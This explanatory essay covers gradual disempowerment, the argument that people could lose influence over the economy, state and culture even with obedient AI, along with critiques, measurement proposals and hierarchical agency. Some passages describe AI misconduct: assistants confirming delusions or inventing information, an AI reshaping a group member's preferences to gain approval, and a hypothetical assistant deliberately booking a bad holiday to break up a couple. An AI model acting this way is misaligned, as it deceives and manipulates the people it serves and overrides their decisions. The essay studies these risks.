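# Aligning societies, not only AI models: proposals against gradual disempowerment

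## What it means for a society to be aligned, and why aligned AI models may not keep it so

Ecosystem alignment, which some writers call civilizational or system-wide alignment, is the goal of keeping a whole society of interacting humans, AI systems and institutions serving human interests. It extends the older idea of AI alignment, which concerns whether a single AI system does what people want. The motivation is a worry about gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. On this view, people could end up with little say over how their world runs even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

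The standard statement of the worry is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Jan Kulveit works in the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and his five coauthors come from universities, a British research funding agency and small research organizations. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with people misusing AI or a hostile AI abruptly seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could lose power gradually without either of these happening.

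### One definition for models and societies

Kulveit and colleagues use one definition of alignment for both machines and societies: the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. When researchers call an AI model aligned, they usually mean only that it follows the intentions of its developer or operator and, where those intentions conflict, resolves the conflict without doing anything egregious. In a far more demanding sense, an aligned model would serve the considered wishes of all humanity. Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment depends on which of these two meanings a writer is using.

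A societal system is a large arrangement of people and institutions, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that produces outcomes no single member decides. Societal alignment is the degree to which such a system produces what humans want. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say they are claiming only that some mechanisms now keep societies aligned to some degree, and that the spread of AI threatens those mechanisms. They do not claim that present societies satisfy people completely or in every case, and they take no position on whether those societies are just.

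Two kinds of mechanism keep a society aligned with human interests. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company, or refusing to work in an industry one dislikes. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for human labour and thought, which pushes it to serve human interests without anybody intending it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment contributes more than explicit alignment does. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

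Their example is coffee. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly working for their own gain, keep a long chain of production going. The economy serves the buyer because the buyer has money, which comes mainly from paid work. If demand for that work disappeared and nothing else changed, there would be no particular reason for the chain to keep supplying this person. Humans currently fill both roles across the whole economy, as workers and as consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century.

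Rentier states, which live on resource income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Most states depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Rulers of a rentier state have less reason to do so. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army directly. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly. Norway is an exception. It was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that form while a state depends on its people in one way can survive after that dependence ends. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army. A state with capable enough AI might not, and no oil state has ever been in that position.

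Culture has also depended on people. Ideas and customs spread through them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This never kept culture benign, but it limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, an ideology that destroys its human followers could outlive them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

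In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth even as their share of influence shrinks. The labour share of income falls towards zero, but capital ownership or state payments keep households comfortable, and the economy grows fast in directions that have less and less to do with them. Elections continue, but officials rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages of expression have gained new tools and wider audiences while the peoples remain marginal within modern states.

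Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. Entertainment might stay nearly free, but AI-run firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that humans depend on could shut down because serving humans is no longer profitable.

Some people don't object to relative disempowerment. A commenter on an earlier paper, *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, distinguishes a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live very well from one in which they are poor and oppressed, and calls the first acceptable and more or less the default. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Evidence will not settle this disagreement, because it is about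 values. There is also a practical worry that people who are comfortable but not needed would depend on an arrangement they have few means of defending.

### The argument in six claims

Put as premises, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Societal systems now serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two supports hold this alignment up: deliberate human action, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
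3. If the systems come to need people less, both supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme the ability to keep themselves alive.

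None of the six claims mentions a disobedient AI, so when Kulveit and colleagues later discuss what could be done, they conclude that aligning each model is not enough. Suppose AI systems approve a bank's loans, plan a haulier's routes and collect a tax office's revenue, all as instructed and without error. All three organisations still need fewer people than before, and claim 3 is about the need for people. More obedient AI may even speed this up, because managers and ministers will sooner hand work to a system they can trust. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI official under firm control, unlike a human one, builds no power base and raises no objections of conscience.

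Most of the premises are empirical. Evidence could bear on how well societies serve people now, how much of that service depends on people's labour, and whether trouble in the economy spreads to politics. Claim 3 also includes a forecast that AI will displace people across most kinds of work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into harder ones. The division into explicit and implicit support in claim 2 is conceptual, a way of sorting causes. The choice to measure alignment by what people want is also conceptual, and it is awkward to apply to culture because culture shapes what people want.

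Claim 6 leaves out a conceptual step. Alignment, by definition, is about whether people get what they want, while disempowerment is about whether they have influence. A perfectly benevolent custodian could give everybody what they want without consulting them. To infer disempowerment from drift, or drift from disempowerment, one has to add either that people want a say for its own sake or that, without a say, nothing reliably keeps the custodian benevolent. Both additions are plausible, but neither is among the six claims.

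In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, given how flawed human decision-makers are. Davidson also argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI after all or end with a few humans holding power. On the economic side, the argument is that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from capital, which humans own. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied AI workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If it doesn't, governments can tax the wages heavily. Most people might do badly, since few own much capital, but humanity as a whole would stay in charge. Davidson guesses that every human losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme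 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership is a weaker protection than this makes it sound. It is a legal claim that a state must enforce, and somebody who lives off capital alone has no wage to fall back on if the state stops enforcing it. Nor does formal title always carry control. The British tax authority collects in the name of a king who has no say over the money. (English kings lost that say through a civil war and a revolution, however, which makes the example less comfortable for a story of quiet drift than it first looks.)

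The deeper disagreement is about whether competition would push humans out of control. Two rival groups of people might each have obedient AI. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. If that condition is a large disadvantage, the first group wins, and its humans are then no longer in charge. But the disadvantage may be tiny, because the second group's AI can compete just as hard from day to day and defer to its humans only on how to ultimately use the power it gains. If so, Davidson is right and the danger is oligarchy. Even then, a weaker form of the conclusion holds, and Davidson accepts it: aligning every model would not by itself keep societies serving most of the people in them.

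### Objections to the premises

Societies may never have been aligned in the first place. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for AI to explain much of the rise. If citizens are already poor at noticing and correcting what goes wrong, then claim 1 describes a healthier society than the one that exists, and dependence on AI could take hold faster than the argument suggests.

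Kulveit and colleagues do waver here between "fairly aligned" in the claim and some degree of alignment in the footnote, but their argument needs only the weaker reading. A bad government that depends on its people still has a reason to keep them fed and working, and even this minimal alignment would be lost once it no longer depended on them. A low starting point also makes claim 4 more troubling, since there would be more bad incentives for AI to follow. But it weakens claim 2. If elites got their way even while the economy ran on ordinary people's labour, that labour gave people less political influence than the argument implies, and they would lose correspondingly less if it were no longer needed.

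Another objection accepts that there is a drift but holds that people would see it coming, particularly with capable AI to advise them, and would act to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer "not necessarily". Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings further profit, so the same companies put pressure on both the state and the culture that people would use to resist. Using one system to correct another may also leave people more dependent on the system doing the correcting. Foresight also does not resolve a social dilemma. A firm that understands the long-run danger still loses business if it alone keeps its human staff, and a country that forgoes the gains from AI may become weaker than neighbours that did not.

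Davidson thinks this underrates coordination. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, their repeated dealings make stable cooperation possible, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond later. The argument about time is weak, because responding requires effective votes, effective strikes and officials who can refuse orders, and gradual disempowerment weakens all three. The argument about small numbers is better, but a few dozen leaders who coordinate will protect themselves first, and may fail even at that. Rulers often take bad advice when good advice is available, and some would knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich for life and hands their domain to machines afterwards. Davidson also describes how the public could fail to foresee the harm. People who gain from handing work to AI could come to believe that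 doing so is right, buy products that play down the losses, and hear warnings as attacks on their own status.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the fullest case against assuming that the public is passive. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, does not deny that AI could erode human influence. He argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict and include only feedback that strengthens the risk, not feedback that checks it.

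Jedlička argues that people act on what they believe about a technology, true or not, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. These beliefs then turn into movements, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters fought this decade for rules on AI through their union. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it. Artificial companions and carers could add to both camps, since some people will grow attached to them and others will resent them as a limit on their freedom. A single worldwide outcome looks unlikely because the European Union has strong labour protections, China has tight party control and the United States has light rules.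 At the extreme, Jedlička expects a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the anticipated arrival of very advanced AI grow strong enough to redirect its development, use or governance, possibly before the technology arrives.

Part of the charge is unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether markets, states and culture might hold one another in check. They answer that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as easily as it can correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both law and custom. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and argue that AI surveillance and autonomous forces could let a state stop unrest before it exerts any pressure. The historical cases give mixed support, too. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and according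 to claim 3 that dependence shrinks. Resistance of the kind Jedlička expects would therefore have to come early, while people can still withhold something that others need.

Jedlička allows that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt can entrench whoever put it down, and that a long, quiet drift could precede a sudden upheaval. The critique leaves the first five claims mostly intact. It weakens claim 6 and the insistence of Kulveit and colleagues that the loss would be global and permanent. That becomes one of several possible outcomes, and neither side estimates its probability.

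In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, rather than to a new species. They oppose the view that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck.

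Slow change is compatible with an argument about gradual loss. The six claims carry no dates, and slow erosion may be harder to notice than fast. The reason for the slowness matters more. If hospitals, courts and ministries adopt AI slowly because they need human judgement and someone to hold accountable, they will keep relying on people and the condition in claim 3 is never met. If they are slow out of habit or because of old contracts, competition will probably shorten the delay. Kulveit and colleagues list some of the pressures. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions add to the cost of human workers, with few equivalents for AI. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and employers stop paying to train them, so human skill can decline before the automation arrives.

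The two camps differ less in their practical recommendations than in their forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but still want serious reforms to them. They treat alignment as only one part of the defence against AI risks, and the resilience of society as the most neglected part, so they would agree with Kulveit and colleagues that aligning models is not enough. The two groups disagree about how long organizations will keep needing people, which researchers can try to measure.

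## Measuring and protecting human influence over the economy, the state and culture

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests leaving most work on the problem until later. This only works if somebody can detect the loss of human influence while people still have enough of it to act. Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their proposals. They also want to limit AI's influence, strengthen people's, and find out how a whole civilization of people and machines could stay aligned.

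### Indicators for each system

Measuring human influence is hard because there is usually nothing to calibrate against, such as an economy known to serve people perfectly or not at all. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking a range of signs, each with gaps.

| System | Proposed indicator | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Staff who stay on full pay but approve whatever the software proposes |
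| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital | Firms that people own on paper but no longer direct |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and unsupervised AI spending | Decisions a manager signs after seeing only the options an AI selected |
| Culture | Share of popular content created mainly by people | Human authors who write to please a recommendation algorithm |
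| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Whether a relationship changes what the person believes or wants |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Simple laws that officials leave AI to interpret |
| State | Role of AI in law, policy and security forces | Whether officials can still overrule it |
| State | Effect of votes and other democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Voters whose wishes AI has already shaped |

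Wages alone would give a poor warning that people are losing economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that tracked only wages would see no problem until late in the process. Labour's share of GDP can give an earlier warning. If total wages grow from 60 to 80 while the economy grows from 100 to 200, workers are richer but their share falls from 60% to 40%.

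The labour share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI, so Kulveit and colleagues want a separate figure for AI. National accounts would not supply one. When AI software improves a haulier's routes, the gain appears as profit for the haulier or the software company, and statisticians count it as income from capital. Somebody would have to estimate how much of that profit came from the AI. If a tax depended on the estimate, both companies would have a reason to argue for a low one.

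A more direct test is to see how far an organization could manage without its staff. The research group Epoch AI tried this on itself in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), giving AI models work that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standard it expects of people. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Even at 65%, Epoch still needs its staff if a person must repair the work. Results from one small research group are a poor guide to warehouses or tax offices, but those workplaces could run the same kind of test.

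Indicators can also become unreliable once people act on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's coauthors, warns against solutions that improve the measure without fixing the problem. For example, a quota for human-made television might create a job in which people put their names to AI scripts. Douglas also points out that governments, which would collect much of the data, may have incentives to reduce human influence in the long run. These are reasons to use several indicators and to let people outside government collect some of them.

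### Evidence from conversations with AI assistants

Culture is the hardest of the three systems to measure because AI may change what people believe and want before it changes what they visibly do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

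The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels.

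Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant might for example confirm a delusion or invent information, made up 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. These two figures are probably too low, since few people return to tell the assistant about their regrets. But with events this rare, even a small rate of false alarms could push the numbers up, and Sharma and colleagues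 warn against treating them as precise.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot explain all of it, though a change in which users give feedback might.

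The ratings raise more doubt about whether consumers can steer AI companies, because consumer choice corrects a product only when consumers notice what is wrong with it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential for harm. Approval dropped well below average when users had already acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false.

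Situational disempowerment falls short of the structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the text misstates their view. They have lost some influence over that decision, but they can write again, vote against the council or refuse to work for the developer, and the council still depends on residents for taxes and staff. Structural disempowerment would take away those options. It could happen even to a person with accurate beliefs and firm values, if institutions no longer needed to respond to them.

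Sharma and colleagues suggest how one could lead to the other. Before AI agents compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs. Sharma and colleagues cannot test this with their data, which cover single conversations and do not show what the users went on to produce or whom they outcompeted.

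### When AI chooses between human and AI work

Influence also depends on who gets chosen as a supplier, author or applicant, and AI increasingly helps make those choices. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Kulveit coauthored, tested whether language models favour things described by other language models. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models from the same period, all long since surpassed by newer ones.

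Each model saw two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to recommend one. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Some models tend to pick whichever comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They also asked 13 research assistants to choose without knowing who had written which text. If the AI descriptions were simply better, the humans should have preferred them about as often as the models did.

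Human judges did not choose the AI version as often as the models did, at least for products. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89% of the time and the humans 36%. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and for films it disappeared when the weaker GPT-3.5 had done the writing. Only six people judged each set, so the human figures are rough. The small sample might explain the 12-point gap for films, but it probably doesn't explain the 53-point gap for products.

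This kind of bias does not seem to disappear as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own output and can increase it. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had already reported this preference. A model that favours its own work may not favour AI work in general, so Yang and colleagues' study only partly updates the results of Laurito and colleagues, who also had models judge text by other models.

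Laurito and colleagues describe two possible consequences. If AI remains an assistant, people may have to pay for AI writing help to get past AI gatekeepers, which they call a "gate tax". If AI agents start trading on their own account, they may deal mostly with one another and leave out human businesses. Counting how many decisions AI makes would reveal neither problem, because both depend on whom the decisions favour. The paired test is cheap enough for a regulator or a university to repeat whenever a new model appears.

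### Limits on AI influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several direct limits. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in particular fields, and stop AI systems from owning assets or taking part in some markets. They could tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to support households and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Social norms could discourage AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable.

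Governments have enacted parts of this list. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A 2024 Utah law bars public bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person, which makes it harder for an AI to own property in its own name.

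All three leave room for evasion. European regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement, but somebody has to show that an employee who approves nearly every recommendation is not really deciding. In Utah, a company can still hold assets while an AI makes all its decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues expect evasion to get worse. Limits usually require companies to give up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more they gain by evading the rule. Countries have the same incentive, so the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits will mostly be temporary measures, though perhaps important ones on the way to something more durable. Douglas more bluntly calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

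Whether a stopgap is worth its drawbacks depends on what it preserves. A rule that keeps practising judges and doctors in charge of hard cases maintains their skills and means institutions still need them, while a rule that only requires a human signature preserves very little.

### How a remedy can shift the burden

Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds is probably the most popular answer to automation, but it can create what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden, where people use one societal system to correct another and their influence comes to depend only on the system making the correction. In an invented country, for example, households live on wages and a small group of owners receives all other income. At first, wages are 60, taxed at 30%, and other income is 40, taxed at 20%. Then AI takes over most work. Wages fall to 10, AI income reaches 190, and the state taxes both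 at 30% and pays 50 to households.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from other income | 8 | 57 |
| State payments to households | 0 | 50 |
| Household income after tax and payments | 42 | 57 |
| Workers' share of state revenue | 69% | 5% |
| Share of household income that comes from the state | 0% | 88% |

Households are better off by more than a third, and by the usual measures of poverty the policy is a success. But before the change, a general strike would have threatened over two thirds of the government's revenue. Afterwards it threatens a twentieth, while the government can halve household payments without losing any revenue at all. The country has solved its economic problem by making everything depend on the state staying aligned, just when the state has less need of its people, much like the rentier states that live on oil. (It also has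 only 10 left for everything else, compared with 26 before, so the policy assumes that AI has made public services far cheaper.)

Pensioners are a counterexample. Many live mainly on state payments and do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies are careful not to offend them, so votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, under governments that still rely on human officials and soldiers. Nobody knows how well votes alone would protect a whole population whose labour nobody needed.

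The design of the payments could reduce the danger. If households owned shares in AI companies directly, a government could not cut their income by changing a budget, although households would still rely on the government to enforce their ownership. Subsidies for human work would keep more people in jobs where they can refuse to cooperate, but refusing has force only if the work is necessary. An employer can easily ignore a strike by people whose jobs exist only because of a subsidy.

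Burdens can shift between other systems too. A state that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see and hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the state makes policy more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long term.

### Strengthening human influence

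Besides limits on AI, Kulveit and colleagues want to make people better at steering society, starting with democratic processes that are faster, more representative and harder to subvert. Speed matters because an elected assembly that takes two years to change a rule cannot supervise systems that change every month. But a faster process gives voters less time to notice that somebody has misled them, which could make the cultural problem worse.

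A second proposal is to require AI systems, or what they produce, to be highly understandable, so that people can still find their way through law, institutions and science on their own. A tax code that AI drafts might be fairer and close more loopholes than the current one, yet be too intricate for any legislator to debate. Under an understandability rule, the legislature would give up any such gains for a cruder code that its members could follow. The rule would face the same competitive pressure as other limits. Asking another AI to explain the intricate version would be easier, but people would then have to rely on its explanation.

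Forecasting tools could help people act before a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it does not. Suppose traders in one market forecast 6% unemployment if a new AI tax passes, and traders in a parallel market forecast 5% if it fails. The difference may not measure the effect of the tax, because traders may believe that parliament will pass the tax only if unemployment is already rising. Such markets could still inform public debate if used with care, but they do not give the public any power to act on what it learns.

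Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, tools for collective bargaining, and institutions that keep working for people after they no longer need human labour. The last is closer to a restatement of the goal than a method, and most of the others are research directions. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

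### Greenblatt's alternative priorities

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests different priorities in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post of quick guesses written in about an hour and a half. The "intelligence curse" is a closely related worry that powerful institutions that no longer need human labour will stop investing in people. Greenblatt doubts that either process would disempower every human, but he thinks a smaller group might well end up with most of the power.

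Greenblatt's most original proposal is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outsiders customize their models deeply, including by retraining them, without publishing the models for anyone to copy. Many firms could then compete to offer versions loyal to the user, much as rival phone companies can sell services over one company's network. Independent bodies would audit this access or run it themselves, and a narrow set of safeguards would block uses such as making biological weapons.

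This would weaken a company's control over what its model does for people, which few of the limits above address. One commenter objected that the company would keep its profits and the lead it gets from unreleased models. Another replied that competition among the customizing firms could lower prices, and Greenblatt wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the lead. The scheme has to come early because it needs a government willing to impose it on some of the richest companies in the world.

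Greenblatt's other two priorities are public awareness of what AI can do and giving every person an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. Greenblatt thinks good representatives would mostly solve the problem if people had them while still holding power. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that they would help but expects states and corporations to have stronger ones.

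Greenblatt and Douglas also disagree about AI that complements human workers. Douglas wants better tools and tests for teams of people and AI, partly to prolong the period in which such teams outperform AI alone. Greenblatt answers that businesses already have enormous incentives to build these tools, and that building them may speed up AI progress in general, so the period would end just as soon. Greenblatt considers redistribution and the defence of democracy worthwhile, but a less effective use of effort at present.

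Greenblatt and Douglas disagree less than they first appear to about research into aligning a whole civilization. Greenblatt would leave it to trustworthy AI advisers, who could study the problem when people need the answer. Douglas also guesses that the full solution may have to wait for more capable, aligned AI, but would start now, because ideally people would have the answer while they still have the influence to use it.

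## Aligning a whole made of agents: ecosystem alignment and hierarchical agency

Nobody can align a whole civilization without first defining what that would mean. Kulveit and colleagues give ecosystem alignment only one short paragraph at the end of their proposals. They suggest drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but don't say which results would help. They offer no test for whether a society is aligned and no method for aligning one. They also admit that nobody has a compelling picture of a society full of very capable AI in which people still have meaningful influence.

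### Alignment interfaces

The idea goes back at least to the founding of ACS, Kulveit's research group in Prague. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) starts from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI or a company and its government. The founders of ACS thought it quite likely that the problems at different interfaces interact strongly. Suppose a company trains a very persuasive AI that does exactly what the company asks. The interface between company and AI looks fine, but the company can now use the AI to win over legislators, which worsens the interface between company and state. Most researchers study one interface and assume that the others are separate problems, or that the first powerful AI will deal with politics once its creators have aligned it.

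Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, objected in a comment below the announcement. He wrote that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and far more lethal than any other, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for it. He acknowledged that labs also need to stop employees from selling their code and that governments need to understand what the labs are doing, but said the skills involved have almost nothing in common with those needed to build a very intelligent machine that does not kill everyone. He suspected that people were turning to easier problems and drawing a neat diagram to suggest that these were related to the hard one.

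Kulveit replied that the deeper disagreement was about continuity. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump from weak systems that cannot help with alignment to strong ones that kill by default. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, with politics becoming very strange well before anything superintelligent exists and the most powerful AI remaining weaker than the rest of the world combined. In that case, no team could settle politics by building an aligned AI and letting it take charge. People would instead have to solve "ecosystem alignment", which in this early use included coordinating to prevent any superintelligent agent without limits from forming. One commenter shared Yudkowsky's reaction and doubted that continuity was the real disagreement. Another complained that Kulveit used one label for several separate assumptions, such as slow progress and the possibility of AI that is both safe and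 useful for alignment research.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, ecosystem alignment is worth little until somebody solves the technical alignment problem, because a hostile superintelligence would leave no society to align. But this objection does not apply to the case that Kulveit and colleagues later described, in which developers solve that problem and people lose influence anyway. Both sides also face a difficulty raised in another reply, which is that nobody has said precisely what it means to align even one AI with people who disagree, or with one person who is conflicted.

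### A group that disagrees with itself

The ACS announcement includes a toy model of this difficulty. A system H consists of several parts with different wishes, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation rule, such as voting, that turns the wishes into decisions. H could be a country, a company or one person with conflicting desires. An alignment function takes H as its input and is meant to produce an AI aligned with H. *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), a longer treatment based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, argues that this function is unclear until somebody defines "what H wants".

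An example with invented numbers illustrates the ambiguity. Three parts have to choose between options X, W and Y, and the table gives the value of each option to each part.

| Option | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Sum | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | −20 | −8 | −20 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

A majority vote picks X, because parts 1 and 2 prefer it to both alternatives. The highest sum picks W, and the best worst case picks Y. Three AIs could therefore all be "aligned with the group" and work towards different outcomes. Requiring a Pareto-optimal choice, where no part can do better without another doing worse, doesn't help, since all three options qualify. The sum and the worst case also depend on how one compares the parts' scales. If part 3's numbers were a tenth as large, X would have the highest sum and W the best worst case.

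An AI that obeys the vote sacrifices part 3. It could also make the group happier by persuading part 3 to like X, changing the −20 to a 6. Everybody would then approve, and the AI would have followed every instruction. ACS warned in its announcement that an apparently well-aligned AI may have a reason to make its principal, the person or group it serves, less divided in this way.

Serving the parts directly has a different drawback, because the AI may overrule what people actually decided. In an example from *The self-unalignment problem*, a person asks an assistant to plan a holiday with their partner. The assistant calculates that the person would want to leave the partner after enough reflection, so it books a horrible destination to cause the break-up.

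Better bargaining between the parts, an obvious remedy, may favour some parts for poor reasons. The researcher Andrew Critch proved that when the parties hold different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy gives more and more weight to whichever party best predicts what the machine will observe. A part could lose influence merely because it forecasts badly, which Kulveit considers cruel. A market in which parts trade computing time for influence would favour values that take little computation. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit thinks it addresses the right problem but is far from specific enough to turn into code.

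### Agents made of agents

In the toy model, influence runs only from the parts to the decision. Real organizations also influence their members, as when a company tries to make its employees loyal or a state tries to make its citizens patriotic. ACS uses the term "hierarchical agency" for situations in which a whole and its parts are both usefully described as agents. It calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents.

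Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide when a collective counts as an agent. One can predict a system's behaviour from physical laws, from its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If the intentional stance gives a short description that predicts well, it makes sense to call the system an agent. For example, the short sentence "The company wants to enter the Indian market" predicts a lot about what the company will do, whereas a crowd in a shopping mall is easier to understand person by person. Kulveit admits having no satisfactory answer to what turns a group into a superagent.

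Cults show why the relation between a group and its members matters. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit describes a cult as a superagent that drains agency from its members until they behave a little like robots carrying out its strategy. The usual way to check whether a group serves its members is to compare its actions with their preferences, but a cult passes this check because its members have adopted its goals. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging gives the members more power to act. Kulveit hopes for mathematics that can express this difference and even define what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

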